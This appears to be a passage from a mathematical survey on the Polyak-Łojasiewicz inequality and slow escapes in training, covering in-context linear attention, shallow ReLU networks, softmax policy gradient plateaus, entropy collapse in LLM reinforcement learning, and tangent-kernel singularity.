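where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I. It has a saddle at U = 0, c = 0, where ℓ = 0, and its global minima satisfy cU = Γ⁻¹. With one input dimension of variance 1 and very long prompts, ℓ is the two-weight loss minus ½.

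The proof has four steps.

1. **Balance.** The flow keeps c² − ‖U‖² constant, where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. Training starts with c = σ and ‖U‖ = σ, so the two sizes stay equal. The conserved quantity is zero and does not by itself keep the run away from the saddle.
2. **A start below the saddle.** U starts as σ times a positive semidefinite matrix. If σ² < 2/(√d‖Γ‖), where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ, the starting value of ℓ is negative.
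3. **A lower bound on c.** Whenever c = 0, ℓ is zero. The loss never rises along the flow, so c can never reach zero. More precisely, balance implies ℓ ≥ −√d‖Λ‖²c², so c² is always at least g₀/(√d‖Λ‖²), where g₀ is the initial drop below the saddle.
4. **The PL inequality.** The gradient with respect to U is c times a linear function of the remaining error in cU. Its squared length is therefore at least c² times a fixed multiple of ℓ − ℓ*, where ℓ* is the lowest value of ℓ.

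The key third step uses the loss as a barrier. This works because every point with c = 0 has the same loss as the saddle.

In the two-weight case, the proof applies to every starting point (a, a) with a between 0 and √2 and gives a PL constant of a²(1 − a²/2). For a = 0.01 this is 0.0001, half the lowest ratio on the path. This constant guarantees that the loss halves within about 3,500 units of time, while the loss actually halves in 4.2. The proof therefore establishes convergence from arbitrarily small weights but does not usefully estimate the escape time.

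In higher dimensions the constant is even smaller. For 20 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and very long prompts, the best choice of starting weights gives a constant of about 0.0003, although the PL ratio near the end of training is at least 4.5. Much of this gap comes from the proof's use of convenient but loose matrix inequalities.

The theorem covers gradient flow on the loss averaged over infinitely many prompts, with noiseless linear labels and balanced starting weights. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it holds for SGD or other starting weights. They extend the result to prompts whose input variances differ from one prompt to the next. In that setting the trained model reaches a global minimum of the loss but still predicts badly, because one layer of linear attention cannot adjust to the variances in each prompt. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean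 1 and prompts are very long, the model's average prediction is a third of the correct value.

Fitting cU to a fixed matrix is a simple case of matrix factorisation. In *Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2023), Rachel Ward and Tamara Kolda studied the general low-rank case, with gradient steps that alternate between the two factors. They use an unusual random start that gives the factors very different magnitudes, and show that a single PL constant then holds for enough steps to reach the desired accuracy.

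### Transformers trained to copy an algorithm

Several 2026 proofs concern transformers that learn to carry out the steps of a learning algorithm. They differ mainly in how they handle the start of training.

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) assume that training starts near a solution. Their single linear-attention block learns to reproduce the updates of SARSA, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts its estimates of how good each action is. The solutions form a curve, as with the hyperbola uv = 1, because multiplying one weight matrix by a number and dividing another by the same number leaves the output unchanged. They prove the PL inequality in a narrow tube around part of this curve. Training must start close enough to a solution that the whole path is shorter than the distance to the edge of the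 tube, which is the same idea as in Chatterjee's criterion.

The proof requires sufficiently varied training problems and assumes that errors in the two matrices do not largely cancel. It does not cover the initial phase, which Liang and Lai list as a limitation, but their experiments suggest that training gets through that phase anyway. In the SARSA experiment, every solution is at least about 4.5 from the point where all the relevant weights are zero, while the random starting weights have a total norm of about 1, so training starts far outside the tube. The weights still converged to the predicted pattern, although the experiment used Adam, which adapts its step sizes, rather than plain gradient descent.

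For softmax attention, training can start at zero without getting stuck. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, train one such layer to reproduce a single gradient descent step on a classification problem. With all weights at zero, softmax attention averages the examples in the prompt equally. This average carries information about the task, so the gradient is not zero. With linear attention, the gradient would be zero because the attention scores are zero.

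By symmetry, only two numbers change during training: C₁, which sets the size of the output, and C₂, which sets the sharpness of the attention. Zhang and Cao show that gradient descent keeps C₂ between 0 and 2 and C₁ between 0 and about twice its final value. They then use a PL inequality to prove that the loss converges linearly from the first step. The layer cannot copy its teacher exactly, so the lowest loss is above zero and Chatterjee's criterion would not apply.

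This proof allows finite steps, but it assumes the exact average loss, Gaussian inputs and n examples per prompt, where n is at least of order d². The step size can be at most of order 1/n, and the rate per step is proportional to the step size divided by d. The bound on the number of steps therefore grows at least as fast as d³.

Another approach gives the initial phase its own training objective. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026) studies a linear-attention layer that writes out intermediate steps. The layer first learns to copy gradient descent. Once that loss falls below a threshold, training continues with the true regression weights as the target, and the layer learns a faster method with momentum. In this second stage, the training time that guarantees a loss within ε of its minimum grows as a power of 1/ε. Under a PL inequality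 with a fixed constant, it would grow only as log(1/ε), so the theorem shows that training succeeds but not that it converges exponentially. The proof also fixes one block of the weights at zero.

### Runs that pass a saddle on the way

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion objected in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (2022) that the PL inequality cannot hold throughout a run that travels near saddles. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Zhang and colleagues later proved the inequality for whole runs that start near a saddle. But their constant shrinks to zero with the starting weights, so no single constant works for all small starts, and the guaranteed time is far too long. Runs that meet more saddles later pose another problem, because a starting loss below the first saddle's value does not keep the run away from the others.

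Boursier and colleagues instead follow training phase by phase and use the PL inequality only at the end. They train a ReLU network with one hidden layer and squared loss on n mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1. All the weights start at a small size λ. For each hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight a, gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant. Since |a| and ‖w‖ start equal, they stay equal, so it is enough to follow the input weights.

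Let D₊ be the sum of y_k x_k over the examples with positive labels, divided by n, and D₋ the same for negative labels. If D₊ is longer than D₋, training proceeds as follows.

- **Alignment.** The neurons turn while staying very small. One important group lines up with D₊ and another with −D₋.
- **Positive labels.** The group along D₊ grows until it fits the positive labels. Its total squared weight follows the same kind of equation as w² in the two-weight example with equal weights, with exponential growth that levels off.
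- **A second saddle.** The other group is still tiny, so the run remains near a strict saddle for a time of about (1/‖D₋‖ − 1/‖D₊‖) log(1/λ).
- **Negative labels.** The group along −D₋ grows until it nearly fits the negative labels.
- **Convergence.** The run is now close to a point with zero loss, and the PL inequality holds around it with constant ‖D₋‖/2, provided the weights are balanced.

The hard part is proving that training enters the PL region. The first four phases last for a time of order log(1/λ), during which small errors can grow, so the proof has to show that the idle neurons stay small and the fitted ones barely move. The last step is easy by comparison. For a small fixed ε, the run arrives within λ^{ε/29} of the solution, and the inequality holds out to a distance of λ^{ε/240}, which is much larger when λ is small, so the rest of the path stays inside the region.

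For this last step, Boursier and colleagues adapted Chatterjee's argument, which first appeared earlier that year. His theorem does not apply directly, because the ReLU loss lacks second derivatives at some points and the inequality covers only balanced weights. They describe the adaptation as straightforward but leave the proof for a separate note.

An experiment with two training examples and 60 hidden neurons shows the predicted stages. With a step size of 0.001, gradient descent left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000.

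The theorem applies to gradient flow and requires very small starting weights, whose scale λ must shrink exponentially with the number of examples. It also requires at least one neuron in each of two particular sets of starting directions. With random initialization, this is likely only if the network's width grows exponentially with the number of examples. The most restrictive assumption is that the inputs are perpendicular, which ensures that neurons stop turning before they grow. In experiments with other data, neurons kept turning as they grew, so the proof no longer applied.

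## Policies that have collapsed onto a wrong action

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives each action a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected reward. A policy has collapsed when it puts nearly all its probability on one action. If that action is not the best one, the gradient is tiny even though the expected reward is well below its maximum. With a single state, the math is simple enough to trace the policy's whole escape from the wrong action.

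### The gradient of a softmax policy

Suppose there are K actions with fixed rewards between 0 and 1, a problem known as a bandit. A softmax policy has one parameter θ(a), called a logit, for each action, and it chooses action a with probability

π(a) = e^{θ(a)} / Σ_b e^{θ(b)}.

A softmax policy π has expected reward πᵀr = Σ π(a)r(a). We assume that the best action, a*, is unique. The loss f = r(a*) − πᵀr is the expected reward the policy loses by not always choosing a*. The loss can approach its infimum, f* = 0, but never reach it, because softmax gives every action a positive probability.

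When θ(a) rises, π(a) grows at rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and every other π(b) shrinks at rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂(πᵀr)/∂θ(a) = π(a)(r(a) − πᵀr).

The bracket is the advantage of action a, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the policy puts probability 1 − ε on one action, the gradient component for every other action contains a factor of at most ε. The favoured action's component also has size at most ε, because its reward is almost equal to the average. The gradient therefore has length at most √2·ε, whether the favoured action is the best or the worst.

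The component for a* is always positive, so the loss has no critical points and this collapsed region contains no saddle point. The plateau extends to infinity as the logits grow apart.

With two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, the probability p of the better one follows

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

under gradient flow, and the PL ratio is Δp²(1 − p). While p is small it grows in proportion to p², like the weights of the three-layer network near its degenerate saddle. With Δ = 1, p takes 54 units of time to get from 0.01 to ½, and 506 units from 0.001. The PL ratio also tends to zero at the other end, as p approaches 1. The loss there falls roughly as 1/(2t), so convergence is slow even after the escape.

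### An inequality whose constant depends on the policy

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that

‖∇f‖ ≥ π(a*) f.

The proof uses the fact that a vector is at least as long as any of its components. The gradient's component for a* is π(a*)(r(a*) − πᵀr), which equals π(a*)f.

This differs from the PL inequality in two ways. The factor π(a*) depends on the policy and can be arbitrarily small. The loss also appears to the power 1 instead of ½, so even a fixed factor would guarantee only a 1/t rate.

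No fixed constant can replace π(a*). Mei and colleagues' example has rewards (5, 4, 4) and probabilities (2ε, ½ − 2ε, ½). The loss is 1 − 2ε, while the gradient is

(2ε − 4ε², −ε + 4ε², −ε),

whose length is at most 3ε. For ε = 0.001 the policy loses almost a full unit of reward and the gradient has length 0.0024. (Rewards above 1 make no difference here, since dividing them all by 5 rescales both sides equally.) This policy still chooses almost evenly between two actions, so what makes the gradient small is that it has nearly abandoned the best one.

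### Proving escape and finding a rate

The loss is L-smooth with L = 5/2. By the descent lemma, a step of size 2/5 lowers it by at least ‖∇f‖²/5. If π(a*) never falls below c during the run, the non-uniform inequality gives

f_{t+1} ≤ f_t − (c²/5)f_t².

Each step therefore raises 1/f by at least c²/5, and after t steps the loss is at most 5/(c²t).

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) had already proved that the policy converges to the best one, without giving a rate. Since π(a*) tends to 1 and is positive at every step, it has a positive lower bound along the run, so c is positive. For an arbitrary start, then, escape follows from the earlier convergence proof, and the inequality adds a rate, with a constant that depends on the run.

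For three actions with r(1) > r(2) > r(3), a short argument shows why the gradient flow cannot end at a wrong action. The reward never falls, so the flow cannot converge to action 3. Suppose it converged to action 2. The reward would then stay below r(2) throughout, which requires

π(1)(r(1) − r(2)) < π(3)(r(2) − r(3)),

so π(1)/π(3) would stay bounded. But θ(1) always rises, so θ(2) would have to grow without limit to leave action 1 behind. The three logits have a constant sum, so θ(3) would have to fall without limit, and π(1)/π(3) would go to infinity. This is a contradiction. The argument says nothing about how long the flow stays near action 2.

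If the policy starts uniform, we can find the constant without first knowing that the policy converges. As long as no action is more probable than a*, the gradient component for a* is the largest, because a* also has the largest advantage. Its logit therefore increases its lead over the others at every step, and π(a*) never falls below its initial value of 1/K. Mei and colleagues conclude that the loss is at most 5K²/t.

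They also proved that the 1/t rate cannot be improved to a higher power of t. If Δ is the difference between the two highest rewards, the gradient has length at most √2·f/Δ, where f is the loss, and this limits how fast the loss can fall near the optimum. For large t, the loss is at least Δ²/(6t) with any step sizes up to 1. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For three actions with Δ = 0.1, the upper bound from a uniform start is 45/t and the lower bound is about 0.0017/t.

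### Two nearby starts

Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient steps of size 2/5 on rewards (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) from two policies that both put 94% of their probability on the worst action. The policy that started at (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) was close to optimal after 100 steps. The one that started at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) took more than 7,000 steps to get away from the second action.

In the slow run, both good actions gain on the bad one at first, but the second gains faster because it starts with more probability. After about 60 steps it has nearly 90%. The logits of the first two actions then change at rates that differ by approximately

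2(r(1) − r(2))π(1) − (r(2) − r(3))π(3) = 0.2π(1) − 0.8π(3).

The best action loses probability until it is only four times as probable as the worst. The worst action causes this by pulling the average reward below 0.9, which gives the second action a positive advantage. Each advantage is multiplied by the action's probability, which is close to 1 for the second action and small for the best, so the second action gains more at first even though its advantage is smaller. By the time π(1) starts to rise, it has fallen to about 0.004.

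With c = 0.004, the bound 5/(c²t) guarantees a loss below 0.05 only after about six million steps. This bound is loose for the same reason the PL bounds are loose near saddles.

Escape can still be slow. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that, for step sizes up to 1, the loss from some starting policies stays above 0.9Δ for at least C/(Δπ₀(a*)) steps, where π₀(a*) is the best action's initial probability and C is a positive constant. In their experiments with one better action and several equal ones, the escape time also grew in proportion to 1/π₀(a*). Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so lowering the best action's logit by 10 multiplies the delay by about 22,000.

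### Exponential time from a uniform start

Most reinforcement learning problems have many states, and an action affects later rewards as well as the immediate one. A discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, giving an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Mei and colleagues extended their inequality to this setting. The extended version replaces π(a*) with the smallest probability of the best action in any state, and again gives a bound proportional to 1/(c²t). It assumes that training can start from every state.

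Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, then constructed problems with S states and at most three actions per state in which exact gradient steps of size η need at least

(c₁/η) · S^{2^{c₂/(1−γ)}}

iterations to bring the average loss down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The policy starts uniform, and training gives every starting state equal weight.

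The two theorems can both be true because c depends on the problem. On any one problem the loss eventually falls as 1/t, but the constant 1/c² can be extremely large. The guarantee that c ≥ 1/K for a uniform start relies on the best action always having the largest advantage, which is true in a bandit. It does not carry over to problems with several states, where an action's value also depends on what the policy does later.

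Li and colleagues' construction uses this dependence. Its main states form a chain, and in each one the best action gives no immediate reward but leads to earlier states, where a good policy gets a return of almost 1. Another action gives an immediate reward of about ½. Until the policy has improved in the earlier states, this other action has the higher expected return, so training lowers the probability of the best action. The longer this lasts, the longer the recovery takes. The training time for each state is at least about the 1.5th power of that for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state ten places later takes about 10²³.

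The delays compound, as they do for the function of Du and colleagues. But the theorem describes an extreme worst case. It requires γ > 0.96 and at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶ states, and (1 − γ)⁻⁶ is about 244 million at γ = 0.96. The theorem rules out a general polynomial guarantee for plain softmax gradients, but it does not show that typical problems behave this way.

### Rewarding randomness

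A common remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the objective, which becomes πᵀr + τH(π). Here H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy, and τ sets the size of the bonus. Mei and colleagues proved that the new loss g, the distance of this objective below its maximum, satisfies

½‖∇g‖² ≥ τ(min_a π(a))² g.

This is a PL inequality with a varying constant. The smallest probability now stays above a positive bound throughout the run, because even the optimal policy gives every action some probability, so convergence is linear. For a single state, a separate contraction argument gives a better rate, which depends on the smallest probability instead of its square. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends linear convergence to policies without a separate logit for every state and action.

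The cost is that the optimum moves. The new optimal probabilities are proportional to e^{r(a)/τ}, so the policy still chooses worse actions some of the time. For rewards (1.0, 0.9, 0.1):

| τ | Optimal policy | Reward lost | PL constant guaranteed at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.43, 0.39, 0.18) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | (0.57, 0.41, 0.03) | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | (0.73, 0.27, 0.0001) | 0.03 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

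A small τ keeps the policy close to the true optimum but makes the guaranteed convergence rate very slow. Mei and colleagues suggest training with the bonus until a* is the most probable action and then removing it, after which the 1/t bound holds with c ≥ 1/K. The first stage can take on the order of e^{1/τ} steps, and its length depends on Δ, which is unknown in practice. They have only partial results for a bonus that shrinks gradually.

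Entropy also does more to prevent collapse than to reverse it. In the two-action problem, the bonus changes the equation for p to

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²(Δ + τ log((1 − p)/p)).

At p = 0.001 with Δ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the last factor is 1.7 instead of 1. The factor p² remains, so a policy that has already collapsed escapes less than twice as fast.

### Faster updates and sampled actions

Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a). With exact rewards, its update for a softmax bandit is θ(a) ← θ(a) + ηr(a), so the ratio π(1)/π(2) grows by the factor e^{ηΔ} at every step. From the slow start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), again with η = 0.4, the best action overtakes the second after 41 steps. Another method divides the gradient by its length, so the steps do not shrink on a plateau. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that both methods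 converge linearly on the original objective, without changing its optimum.

In practice, however, the learner samples an action from its policy and receives only that action's reward. To get an estimate that is correct on average, the natural gradient method divides this reward by the action's probability and treats the other rewards as zero. Mei and colleagues proved that when rewards are positive, this method has a positive probability of converging to any action, including the worst. The method that divides the gradient by its length can fail in the same way.

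For example, with two actions that have rewards of 1 and 0.9, equal starting probabilities and η = 1, drawing the worse action first raises its logit by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and its probability to 86%. Every further draw of it adds at least 0.9 to the logit, so the probability of drawing the better action shrinks exponentially. Overall, the chance that the run never tries the better action is about 39%.

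The plain softmax gradient avoids this trap because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. After n draws of only the worse action, the probability of the better one is of order 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the better action is certain to be drawn eventually. The small gradient that causes the plateau therefore also keeps the policy from committing too early.

Mei and colleagues describe a general trade-off for methods that have no outside information about which action is best, assuming each action's reward is free of noise. Such a method either converges to the best policy with probability 1 but no faster than 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes fails to reach the best policy. One way around the trade-off is to run several copies of a fast method, since they are unlikely to all fail.

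Later work strengthened the guarantee for plain sampled gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves convergence to the best action with probability 1 for a sufficiently small constant step size, without an entropy bonus or variance reduction. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to logits that are linear functions of given features, under conditions on the features and rewards. Its proof shows that the expected reward eventually exceeds the reward of each worse action in turn, after which that action's probability goes to zero. These guarantees cover only the eventual outcome, so a run may still spend a very long time near a wrong action first.

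### Replacing the softmax or filtering its gradient

The factor π(a) in the gradient comes from the exponential function in the softmax. Mei and colleagues replaced it with the escort transform, π(a) = |θ(a)|^p / Σ_b |θ(b)|^p. The gradient then contains π(a)^{1−1/p}, which is larger than π(a) when the probability is small. With step sizes that grow with the logits, the loss in a bandit is at most

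9K^{1/p} / (c^{2−2/p} t)

for p = 1 or p ≥ 2. At p = 2 the bound depends on 1/c instead of 1/c², and at p = 1 it does not depend on c at all. The price is a factor K^{1/p}, which is largest at p = 1, where the transform also has kinks. In an experiment on handwritten digits with a neural network and sampled batches, softmax training stalled on plateaus, while escort training with p = 4 did not.

In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) change the parametrisation and the bonus together. The choice they study most, based on Tsallis divergences, makes an action's probability fall as a power of its logit instead of exponentially. With Tsallis parameter ½, an action whose logit is 10 below the normalising level keeps 1/36 of its reference probability, compared with about 1/22,000 under a softmax.

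The regularised objective satisfies an inequality of PL form whose constant depends on the smallest of a set of weights derived from the policy. Projecting the parameters back into a region where these weights have a positive lower bound keeps training there and gives a single PL constant. For the softmax with an entropy bonus, this constant is exponentially small in the parameters of the problem, but for the Tsallis version it shrinks only polynomially. The result covers sampled gradients and problems with many states, and also gives a polynomial guarantee for the original reward. The drawbacks are modest by comparison. The bonus still biases the policy, and computing the probabilities requires solving a one-dimensional equation in each state. The theory also still assumes separate parameters for every state and action.

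In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) keep the softmax but filter its gradient. They multiply each action's contribution by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the action's advantage times log(1/π(a)). In the limit of a sharp gate, actions with negative advantage contribute nothing, so bad actions can no longer make a mediocre one look attractive. Starting from the policy (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the method escapes much faster than the plain gradient.

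For a policy near a wrong action j, they prove that the flow either leaves the surrounding region or makes action 1, the best one, as probable as j within a time of

(4K/((r(1) − r(j))ε₀)) · log(π₀(j)/π₀(1)), where ε₀ = 1 − π₀(j).

Mei and Osband describe this bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio. That understates the delay, because the theorem also requires π₀(1) ≥ ε₀/K. The factor K/ε₀ is therefore at least 1/π₀(1), and the bound grows at least as fast as 1/π₀(1). With two actions, the gate hardly changes the speed of escape from a small p. It removes the pull towards the wrong action but not the factor π(a*). Mei and Osband also give an example in which states share parameters and the method has a suboptimal fixed point. In their digit experiments with a shared network, however, the method recovered faster than the plain gradient.

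### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy that chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its entropy often falls quickly during training, and its performance then stops improving. Shen (2025) analyses this in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, using an inequality like that of Mei and colleagues, for a softmax policy with a separate logit for every token in every context.

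Shen proves that the gradient norm is at most twice the entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy has almost stopped learning. The converse fails, as the (5, 4, 4) example shows. If the gradient norm is at most ε, the reward lost on a given prompt is at most ε/C, where

C = (largest probability of any optimal response) / (√H · number of prompts)

and H is the maximum response length. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Even if the model gives every token of the best response a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of only 0.00003. A small gradient therefore says very little about how good a long response is, unless the model already produces optimal responses fairly often.

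Adding an entropy bonus of size λ improves the dependence on the gradient from ε to ε²/λ, but it introduces a bias of up to λH log A when there is a single optimal response, where H is the response length in tokens and A is the vocabulary size. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, keeping this bias below 0.1 requires λ below 0.0001. In a synthetic problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were.

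To remedy this, Shen computes the entropy only over the more probable tokens in each context and adjusts λ during training. The method helped in the synthetic problem even when optimal actions were very rare, and it outperformed the baselines on several mathematics benchmarks. The analysis explains why an ordinary bonus can be too indiscriminate for a large vocabulary, but it does not give an escape time for a real language model, where different contexts share the same weights.

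## Collapsed features and singular tangent kernels

A network's features are the values its last hidden layer computes for an input. If two inputs have the same features, the network gives them the same output, whatever its output weights. For squared loss, the tangent kernel matrix determines how much this collapse shrinks the gradient.

### From rank to the PL ratio

Suppose a network has m parameters, one output and n training examples. Let e be the residual, the vector of the n outputs minus their labels, so that the loss is f = ½‖e‖². Let J be the n × m matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule ∇f = Jᵀe, so

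‖∇f‖² = eᵀJJᵀe = eᵀKe, where K = JJᵀ.

When f* = 0, the PL ratio is eᵀKe/‖e‖², where K is the tangent kernel. This is an average of the eigenvalues of K, each weighted by its eigenvector's share of the squared residual ‖e‖². The ratio is therefore at least λ_min(K), the smallest eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, K is the single number u² + v², so the ratio equals K.

Suppose two inputs have the same feature vector h, and training adjusts only the output weights. Then K is ‖h‖² times the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, with eigenvalue 2‖h‖² along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). If the labels are 1 and −1 and the network outputs 0 for both inputs, the residual is (−1, 1). The gradient is zero although the loss is 1, because the two examples contribute equal and opposite gradients.

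If the labels agree, the residual is a multiple of (1, 1) and the shared features do not prevent the fit. This is why "neural collapse", which merges features only within a class, need not slow the fit. More generally, if the features of all n inputs span only k dimensions, the output weights contribute at most k non-zero eigenvalues to the tangent kernel, and adjusting these weights can remove only the part of the residual that lies in the corresponding directions.

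Earlier layers may still be able to separate the features. Take a network with output a(wx + b), inputs 1 and −1, and labels 1 and −1. Its loss simplifies to

(aw − 1)² + (ab)².

When w = 0, the features coincide and K is b² times the matrix of ones plus 2a² times the identity, so its eigenvalue along (1, −1) is 2a². If a ≠ 0, the gradient with respect to w separates the features immediately. If a = 0 as well, then for every b the gradient is zero, the loss is 1, and the point is a strict saddle. Shared features therefore stop gradient descent only if the layers below cannot separate them. In a ReLU network, this happens when every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive on both inputs, because small changes to earlier weights then do not affect the output.

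For a two-layer linear network the link with rank is exact. Let W₁ and W₂ be square matrices trained to make W₂W₁ equal a target matrix, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss. Then

λ_min(K) = σ(W₁)² + σ(W₂)²,

where σ is the smallest singular value, which is zero exactly when a matrix lacks full rank. This is the matrix version of u² + v². K is singular only if both matrices lack full rank, so a low-rank product does not by itself make the gradient vanish.

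### The singular set

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, build a theory of training on this identity. Their PL* condition is the PL inequality on a region with f* replaced by zero:

½‖∇f‖² ≥ μf.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality holds with constant μ wherever λ_min(K) ≥ μ. The singular set consists of the parameters where λ_min(K) = 0, or equivalently where J has rank below n. Away from this set, the map from parameters to outputs is a submersion, the property that Boumal and colleagues' structure theorem relies on.

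Counting conditions suggests how large the singular set is. Suppose m ≥ n and the first n − 1 rows of J are independent. J loses full rank if its last row lies in their span, which imposes m − n + 1 conditions on that row's m entries. The singular set should therefore have codimension m − n + 1, meaning its dimension is lower than that of the whole space by this number. In the two-weight example, the codimension is 2 in a plane, so the singular set is a single point, the saddle. With a million parameters and 50,000 equations, the codimension would be 950,001. Liu and colleagues conclude that PL* holds, for a small enough μ, on most of the parameter space but not all of it.

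The count assumes that J has no special structure, but the J of a network does have some. For a(wx + b), with three parameters and two equations, the count gives a line, but the singular set is the whole plane a = 0. For the three-layer loss ½(xyz − 1)², it gives isolated points, but the singular set consists of the three coordinate axes. Both sets still have zero volume, but the plane divides the space in two, so a training run may have to cross it.

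Gradient flow can pass through a point where K is singular without stalling. In the a(wx + b) example, the flow from a = 0.1, w = −1 and b = 0 crosses a = 0, where K is singular, and reaches a minimum where a and w are both negative. The PL ratio still never falls below 1.98, because the residual always points along (1, −1), an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 2(a² + w²). Practitioners can use λ_min(K) as a diagnostic during training, but a value of zero does not prove that training has stalled.

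Liu and colleagues show that at any point where the tangent kernel K is singular, training would stall for some labels. One can choose the labels so that the whole residual lies in a direction with eigenvalue zero, which makes the gradient zero while the loss is positive. If a model has fewer parameters than equations (m < n), K has rank at most m and is therefore singular everywhere, so no region satisfies PL* for all labels.

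The qualifier "for all labels" is needed because PL* can hold for some labels and fail for others. For example, a model with one parameter w might output w for each of two inputs. With labels 1 and −1, the loss is w² + 1. Its gradient is zero at w = 0, where the loss is 1, so PL* fails, although the ordinary PL inequality holds with f* = 1. With both labels equal to 1, the loss is (w − 1)², and PL* holds with μ = 2 even though there are fewer parameters than equations.

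Fitting n examples with a network that has c outputs means satisfying cn equations, so on a very large dataset even a model with billions of parameters may not have more parameters than equations. For such cases, Liu and colleagues require the inequality only where the loss exceeds some ε. They conjecture but do not prove that many large systems behave as if they had more parameters than equations until training stops.

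### How wide networks avoid the singular set

Suppose λ_min(K) equals λ₀ at the start and falls by at most ℓ per unit of distance. Within a distance of λ₀/(2ℓ) it is still at least λ₀/2, so PL* holds there with constant λ₀/2. By Chatterjee's criterion, the gradient flow stays in this ball and its loss converges linearly to zero if the starting loss f₀ satisfies

f₀ < λ₀³/(16ℓ²).

A wide network meets this condition because its ℓ is small. In the usual parametrisation, each of its many weights has little influence on the output. The weights as a whole must still move a minimum distance to fit the data, but each one moves only slightly, so the derivatives in J barely change.

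Liu and colleagues make this precise for networks with smooth activation functions. Within distance R of a random initialization, the second derivatives of the output are at most of order R^{3L}/√width, up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of hidden layers. Earlier results show that λ₀ is positive for very wide networks unless the training data are degenerate. If the output layer applies a non-linear function, K can change substantially during training, but PL* still holds as long as the slope of that function stays above some ρ > 0, so linear convergence does not require a nearly constant kernel.

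The width they need for a PL* constant of μ is of order

n / (μ^{6L+2}(λ₀ − μ/ρ²)²),

up to logarithmic factors. For a linear output (ρ = 1) and μ = λ₀/2, halving λ₀ multiplies the required width by 2^{6L+4}. That is a factor of 1,024 with one hidden layer and about four million with three. The formula also leaves out constants that grow with the number of examples.

Islamov and colleagues' objection to unrealistic widths applies here. In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) likewise count "extreme width" among the restrictions that existing proofs rely on. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*. A network whose kernel stays fixed during training cannot learn new features, and feature learning is much of what makes deep networks useful.

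A more basic limitation is that the theorem cannot establish escape from a singular point, because λ₀ is zero there and no positive starting loss can satisfy the criterion. The theorem explains why very wide networks, started in the usual way, never come near a collapsed region, but not why a network that starts in one or drifts into one should get out.

### Linear networks, finite width and transformers

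The first results for networks covered only the neighbourhood of the solutions. *Characterization of Gradient Dominance and Regularity Conditions for Neural Networks* (Zhou and Liang, 2017) studied linear networks with square weight matrices. It showed that, under standard assumptions on the data, every weight matrix has full rank at every global minimum, and gradient dominance holds near each minimum. It also proved similar results for linear residual networks, near global minima of full rank, and for networks with one non-linear hidden layer.

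They also found that the shortcuts in residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, improve the constant near the origin. With one weight per layer and a shortcut around each layer, the network multiplies its input by (1 + u)(1 + v). Its kernel is (1 + u)² + (1 + v)², which equals 2 at zero weights, compared with 0 without shortcuts. The advantage depends on where the shortcuts are. If a single shortcut spans both layers, the factor becomes 1 + uv, and the kernel at zero weights is 0 again.

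Recent work tries to establish PL inequalities outside the neighbourhood of the solutions without requiring enormous width. According to Aich and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved local PL inequalities for two-layer linear networks under relaxed assumptions on width, step size and initialisation. Aich and colleagues' own theorem covers non-linear networks of finite width. It shows that the PL constant is at least λ₀ − ℓr on a region of radius r around the starting point, provided this bound is positive. Gradient descent then converges linearly if it stays in the region.

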